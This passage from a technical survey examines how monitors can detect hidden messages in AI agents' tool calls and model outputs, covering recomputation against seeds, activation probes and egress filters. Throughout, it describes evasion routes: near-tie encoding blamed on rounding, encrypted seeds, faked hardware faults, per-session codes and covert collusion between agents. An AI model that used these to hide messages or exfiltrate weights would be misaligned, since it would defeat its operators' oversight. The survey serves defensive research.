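A change in the mix of tasks can produce the same suspicious result as in the tool example, even with no hidden message. Suppose the agent uses A for 90% of calls in programming tasks and 50% in research tasks, and normally makes equal numbers of calls in each. Its average is 70%, but 200 calls from a week of research would split about evenly. The warden therefore has to compare research tasks only with other research tasks, which leaves fewer events for each comparison.

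Retries can be almost as misleading. If A fails on one call in five and the agent then tries B, the log shows an A-to-B ratio of about 61:39 even though the agent's preferences have not changed. Counting only the first attempt at each step solves this. For delays, the warden can subtract the server's response time if the log records it separately, but the time the model takes to respond also depends on how busy its provider is.

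Collecting more events reduces chance variation but does not correct an outdated baseline. If an update lowers the agent's use of A from 70% to 65%, the difference is 1.5 standard errors in 200 independent calls but nearly 8 in 5,000. The larger sample would give the warden very strong evidence that the agent's choices had changed, but none that they carried a message.

Even rewording the information an agent receives can change its choices. Huang and colleagues reworded the observations in 134 ALFWorld tasks without changing the situation they described, and the agent made the same choice in only 49% of steps. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* that the test kept the secret key for each step fixed, so it measured drift in the agent's own choices. A baseline for a task may therefore shift a lot when the wording of the observations changes.

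Another obstacle is that each task produces few events. Successful ToolBench tasks took about seven steps on average, so matching the 2,000-packet samples that Gianvecchio and Wang used would require around 280 tasks, all from the same version of the agent and preferably of the same kind. A company that runs one agent on thousands of similar customer requests could collect that many, but a person whose agent does a few unrelated errands a day could not. Pooling tasks also helps less if the sender follows the square-root law and hides fewer bits per call as the log grows.

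A warden who controls the agent can partly avoid these problems by rerunning it on the same tasks with recorded tool responses. This removes differences in tasks and server delays, but the reruns are not a clean baseline if the model itself hides messages. Measuring the steganographic gap requires no baseline, but it does require a task where the hidden message improves the receiver's results.

### Studies of language-model agents

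No published study appears to have tested whether a warden who doesn't know the code can find hidden payloads in real agent logs. The 100% detection rates for some network channels therefore don't show how well these methods would work on agents.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an experiment in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents from different companies bid for contracts, review grant applications or check code while some of them secretly coordinate. A detector would combine the timing and rhythm of the agents' actions, the entropy of their tool calls, shifts in their wording and two tests of whether their behaviour predicts the outcome. The colluding agents would revise their code up to eight times to evade it. Every number in the results tables is an "illustrative placeholder", so the paper provides no evidence that the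 detector works.

Tests based on outcomes are worth trying because they don't depend on an unusual mix of actions. Suppose a bidding agent checks either the price or the sales history first, and then either supplier A or supplier B wins. In 70 of 100 auctions, A wins after the agent checks the price first, or B wins after it checks the history first. Randomly shuffling the winners gives about 50 such matches, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 would be strong evidence of a connection. The connection could still be innocent if the type of contract affects both the order of the checks and the winner. Colluding agents could also defeat this test by using a shared list of random bits to decide when to reverse the code.

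Ghanem also reviews three earlier collusion detectors. Audit the Whisper tests for statistical links between agents' outputs, but in environments without tools. Colosseum infers collusion from how much the agents' decisions worsen the outcome, instead of testing for a hidden signal. NARCBench requires access to the models' activations.

Watermarking studies have tested an easier task, which is finding a known signal in an agent's actions with the secret key. In An and colleagues' method, the key and the agent's last three actions determine which actions to favour next. The tester counts how often the agent took a favoured action, then repeats the count with 1,000 random keys. Because the agent's habits affect all the counts alike, this avoids the problem of dependent actions. Across three small models and three benchmarks, watermarked logs scored between 2.5 and 11.4 standard deviations above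 the random keys, while logs without a watermark scored between −0.9 and 0.2.

A warden without the key may be able to learn something about a code that repeats itself. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave simulated attackers 200 watermarked logs and the watermarking method, but not the key. The attackers estimated which actions the watermark favoured in each situation and edited 50 other logs to match. For three designs that reuse the same preferences whenever a situation recurs, between 9 and 41 of the 50 forgeries passed as watermarked. Only one passed when every session had its own preferences.

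This shows that a repetitive code can leave a learnable pattern in an agent's choices, which suggests that a careful sender would change the code for every session. It doesn't show that a warden could discover the code, since the attackers already knew that the logs contained a watermark and how it worked.

Most research on unusual agent logs aims to detect mistakes and attacks. *TrajAD* (2026) lists invented parameters, endless loops and redundant actions among the common anomalies. These are unreliable signs of a hidden message, since a badly confused agent might show all of them without having one, and an agent that has one might show none.

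The detector in *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first averaged the steps of each log, which discarded their order, and its F1 score stayed below 0.70. Comparing each log with its task raised the score to about 0.82. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks whether recurring sequences of calls meet set conditions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis achieved an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. It also mentions a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic logs and wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless logs.

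Because detection is so uncertain, removing the agent's freedom to encode anything may be more practical. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter that puts the fields of every request in a standard order before sending it. Random delays weaken a timing code, but only a fixed release schedule closes the timing channel completely. *AgenticOS* sends requests in batches and pads outputs to fixed sizes. Such measures slow the agent down, but they require no baseline or knowledge of the code.

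Ji and colleagues found that renaming a tool can stop even the intended reader from decoding earlier action watermarks, and that making a watermark robust to rewording reduces its capacity per step by about half. In the example with tools A and B, the developer could also let a separate program choose between them at random, so that the choice no longer depends on the agent. The agent could still send a bit by deciding whether to make the call at all, and Metere accepts that no filter can close this leak.

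## What output tests and internal inspection each miss

Most of the tests so far treat the model as a sealed box. Whoever runs the model can also open the box and look for the message in its activations. One argument for keeping output tests anyway is that they catch hidden content that internal inspection misses. It has three premises:

1. A message can enter an output after the model has computed its activations.
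2. The activations then contain nothing about the message that the text does not also show.
3. The message changes the output in a way that a test can detect.

Whether they hold depends on where the message comes from: the model's learned weights, the prompt, the random selection of tokens, or the software around the model.

### Messages added when a program picks the token

In the earlier example with "blue", "grey" and "clear", the sender altered the sampler, the program that picks each token from the model's scores. The model finishes computing the activations for that position before the sampler picks "grey", so they are the same whichever word it picks.

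The model reads each chosen word before it computes the next one. Its later activations depend only on the prompt and the text so far, so anyone with the same model, prompt and text could recompute them. A probe on these activations therefore can't extract anything about the message that isn't already in the prompt and the text. If the sender encrypts the message and every word keeps its usual probability, the activations look ordinary.

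Checks that compare activations have the same limit. In some methods, the company running a model sends a compressed record of the activations with each answer for the customer to verify. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company could write any text it liked, run the model over it and record activations that match perfectly.

The first two premises therefore hold for an altered sampler, but the third can fail because a perfectly secure method leaves the distribution of texts unchanged. In that case, a tester with only the text does no better than the probe.

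### Checking each token against the seed

A tester who also has the random numbers can do much better. They come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this against an attacker who controls a server and hides the model's own weights in its answers:

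1. A separate server logs every prompt and answer with the seed and the version of the model.
2. An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model takes a random sample of the logs.
3. It runs the model once over the prompt and answer together, which gives the scores for every position.
4. It regenerates the random numbers, works out which token the sampler should have picked at each position, and compares it with the token the server sent.

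The comparison runs the trusted copy over the answer as sent because, if the copy generated its own answer, it might continue differently after the first mismatch, and all the later tokens would look wrong.

In a common sampling method, the correct token is the one with the highest value of

l(i)/T + g(i)

where l(i) is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g(i) is a random number derived from the seed. With a temperature of 1 and log-probabilities as scores, an invented example looks like this:

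| Word | Log-probability | Random number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| grey | −1.39 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| clear | −1.39 | 0.30 | −1.09 |

The correct word is "grey". If the server sent "blue", the check reveals a deviation, even though "blue" is the most likely word. A statistical test has to accept all three words because each is plausible, but only "grey" matches the seed. The earlier argument that some messages escape every test of the output still holds, because it assumed that the warden had only the outputs. Recomputation needs the weights to run the model, but it examines only the tokens, so it is best seen as an output test with extra records.

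### Rounding errors

The trusted copy rarely reproduces a run exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that kept three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt, with no random selection, produced 80 different answers.

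In their own tests with a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched. Mismatches are most likely where two words' sums are nearly tied. If the random number for "grey" were 0.90 instead of 1.10, its sum would be only 0.007 above the sum for "blue", and a rounding error could reverse the order. A sender can exploit near-ties by choosing either word and blaming any mismatch on rounding.

Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens were branching points of this kind. If n tokens would pass the check at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ n bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the sender to less than 0.5% of the capacity available without it. The false positive rate was below 1% according to the abstract and 0.01% according to the main text. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one day.

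The result looks less reassuring for a very large operator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) converts the 0.5% into about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 processors running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to leak the same terabyte in under three days. Small secrets are also hard to protect, because a 500-token answer could carry 50 hidden bits, or about six characters.

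These figures are upper limits. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested actual hiding methods on four open models. When there was no hidden message, 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm at every mismatch would be useless.

Their test looks at how wide the margin was at each mismatch and accumulates evidence over many answers. From honest answers, they estimate an upper limit q for the share that contain a mismatch with a margin above some threshold. The evidence starts at 1, and each new answer multiplies it by

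1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ controls how strongly the test reacts. With q = 0.2 and λ = 2.5, an answer with a mismatch triples the evidence and one without halves it. For an honest server, the average factor is at most 0.2 · 3 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. The alarm goes off at 200. Allowing for errors in estimating q, the chance that an honest server ever triggers it is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and the server software stay the same.

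Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a sender who doesn't know the seed and one who does and uses only near-ties. The table shows the second sender at the highest rate they tried:

| Model | Sender without the seed: median answers until alarm | Sender with the seed: bits per token | Sender with the seed: caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
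| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

No honest series of answers set off the alarm. The two models on which the informed sender escaped detection had more mismatches to begin with, which made the hidden data harder to detect. The 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, so the sender could hide about 2,100 bits, or some 260 characters, without setting off the alarm.

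Exact reproducibility would remove this cover. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has released software that makes a large model's calculations reproducible, apparently with little loss of speed. A single mismatch would then prove a deviation, and relatively few checks would be needed. If a server altered one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 3,200 answers would have a 96% chance of including an altered one.

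### Messages in the seed and the surrounding software

Even exact recomputation cannot detect a message that is used as the seed. In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) used a 32-bit payload as the seed and generated text normally. A receiver with the same model and prompt tries all 4.3 billion possible seeds to find the one that produces the text. This recovered the payload from 84.5% of 750 texts, including 97% of English news stories but only 57% of computer programs, where many tokens are almost certain and reveal little about the seed.

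A sender can use an encrypted message as the sampling seed. Recomputing the output from the recorded seed reproduces every token, and the model's weights and probabilities are unchanged. A warden could recover the seed but couldn't tell the encrypted message from any other random number. The remedy is to stop the sender from choosing the seed. Cankaya and colleagues describe a suitable procedure for random numbers in network traffic. Each party commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither controls the result.

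The software around the model can also send a message without changing the model's words. It can delay an answer, change the order in which data packets leave the building, or cut an answer short and report a hardware fault. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 processors has about 96 real faults a day. If the software faked 96 faults a day and chose where to cut off answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each fault could carry log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits, for a total of about 1,200 bits a day. Recomputation can confirm the words that arrived but not why they stopped, and a probe would not help because the model ran normally. A warden would have to check the timing and the number of faults.

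### Messages the model has learned to hide

If a model has learned during training to hide messages, a trusted copy with the same weights will hide them too, so every token will match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case. Recomputation helps only if the trusted copy has different, clean weights. By comparing outputs, Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens that a server was using a compressed version of a model. Comparing internal activations revealed it within two tokens. Either comparison would also flag a model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose.

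Another possibility is to rerun the training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A successful replay is good evidence that the weights came from the declared data, but it can't show that the data was harmless.

Westphal and colleagues studied the case where nobody has a clean version of the model for comparison. They describe a bank or hospital that downloads an open model and runs it offline to protect private data. An attacker has already fine-tuned the model to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in ordinary text, which the organization later publishes. In the experiments, each prompt contained a four-letter secret, and 32 output tokens each carried one bit of it. Between 9% and 78% of the texts contained the whole secret without error, depending on the model, the code and the training.

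Fine-tuning for any purpose changes a model's outputs, so a shift from the base model (the version before fine-tuning) doesn't show what the fine-tuning was for. Perplexity and KL divergence rose in the leaking models, but mostly within the range that Westphal and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider typical of heavy fine-tuning. They also calculate that a model could hide 10 bits per token with a divergence of only about 0.04 bits. That example is less convincing because it assumes that the required token always has a probability of 30%. Hiding 10 bits requires 1,024 separate groups of tokens, and at most three of those groups can contain a token that likely.

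Tests of the text were of some use. Westphal and colleagues trained classifiers on texts with known payloads. The classifiers completely broke an earlier code but did less well against the new codes.

### The probe and its baseline

The researchers recorded the activations at several layers while the models wrote 1,000 texts, each with a different known secret. They trained two kinds of probe. One kind predicts each of the secret's 32 bits and requires knowledge of the code. For most codes, it was right 95% to 100% of the time at the final layer of the leaking models, compared with about 60% for base models. The final layer determines the next token, and anyone who knows the code can read the bit from the token itself, so the high accuracy at that layer is not very impressive.

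The other probe uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict the secret's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and doesn't require the code. Its score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

A high score alone is weak evidence of a leak, because the secret is in the prompt and any model that reads the prompt may have some trace of it in its activations. The baseline is therefore the score of the same kind of probe on the base model with the same prompts. The paper reports up to 33% higher accuracy for the fine-tuned models, with the clearest differences in the later layers. A leaking model uses the secret to choose words as it writes a summary, so the secret has to stay available in its activations. In a model that isn't leaking, the secret is irrelevant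 to the summary and there is little reason for it to stay available.

In a control experiment, the researchers scrambled the bits so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. The probe that doesn't need the code still scored 0.51 on one version of Ministral-8B, compared with 0.25 for the base model. But it scored only 0.22 on a version in which training had changed all the weights, so it would have missed that version.

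In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models and added a small neural network as a second probe. They flagged a model only if its score exceeded a threshold at every layer they tracked. Each probe missed a different leaking model, but together they caught all five. They also found that further training can produce models that still leak secrets but that neither probe detects.

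Restricting the test prompts restored detection. The researchers replaced the varied prompts with a single sentence, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and changed only the task and the object. Differences in wording also change the activations, which can obscure the trace of the secret. When the wording is fixed, the secret accounts for more of the variation, so a probe can find it more easily. As the share of these prompts in a batch of 2,000 rose, the leaking models' scores moved further from the baseline, and both probes could again identify all five. The base models received the same prompts, which rules out the possibility that uniform prompts make secrets easier to read in any model.

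The evidence for probes is strong but narrow. The tester has to guess what kind of secret the model might leak, then plant known examples of it to train the probe. The thresholds in the follow-up allow 5% false positives, but they come from unmodified base models. The bank would need to know how often a probe flags a model with harmless fine-tuning, and that can't be learned from these thresholds.

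### Which tests work where

In the table, "experiment" means that published tests support the entry, and "theory" means that it follows from how the method works.

| Where the message enters | Statistical tests and searches of the output | Recomputation | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | Shifts resemble those of ordinary fine-tuning (experiment) | Misses it if the copy has the same weights (theory) | Often catch it, but can fail (experiment) |
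| Prompt | Find some messages when the tester knows the phrase (experiment) | Misses it (theory) | Unknown |
| Selection of tokens | Catch crude codes (experiment), miss perfectly secure ones (theory) | Catches it, except at some low rates (experiment) | Add nothing to the prompt and text (theory) |
| Seed | Miss it (theory) | Misses it if the sender chose the seed (theory) | Miss it (theory) |
| Surrounding software | Catch some timing codes in network traffic (experiment) | Misses timing and faked faults (theory) | Miss it (theory) |

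Output tests therefore catch what internal inspection misses when information is hidden by an altered sampler or in timing. For a careful sampler code, however, the successful test needs the seed as well as the output. For learned weights, the evidence favours internal inspection. Measuring the steganographic gap could help wherever the message is in the text, because the gap depends on whether the message is useful, regardless of how it got there.

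The least explored case is hidden information that comes from the prompt. Tailor and colleagues put both a phrase and an encoding rule in the prompt, and an ordinary model used the rule to hide the phrase in its output. Recomputation uses the same prompt, so it reproduces the hidden phrase. A probe might find the phrase in the activations, but it might also do so when the model has only read the phrase. A fair baseline would be the same model with the same phrase in its prompt but no instruction to hide it. No one appears to have published that comparison. For now, an operator who has the prompts would probably do better to read them, although an instruction to hide something can itself be encoded.
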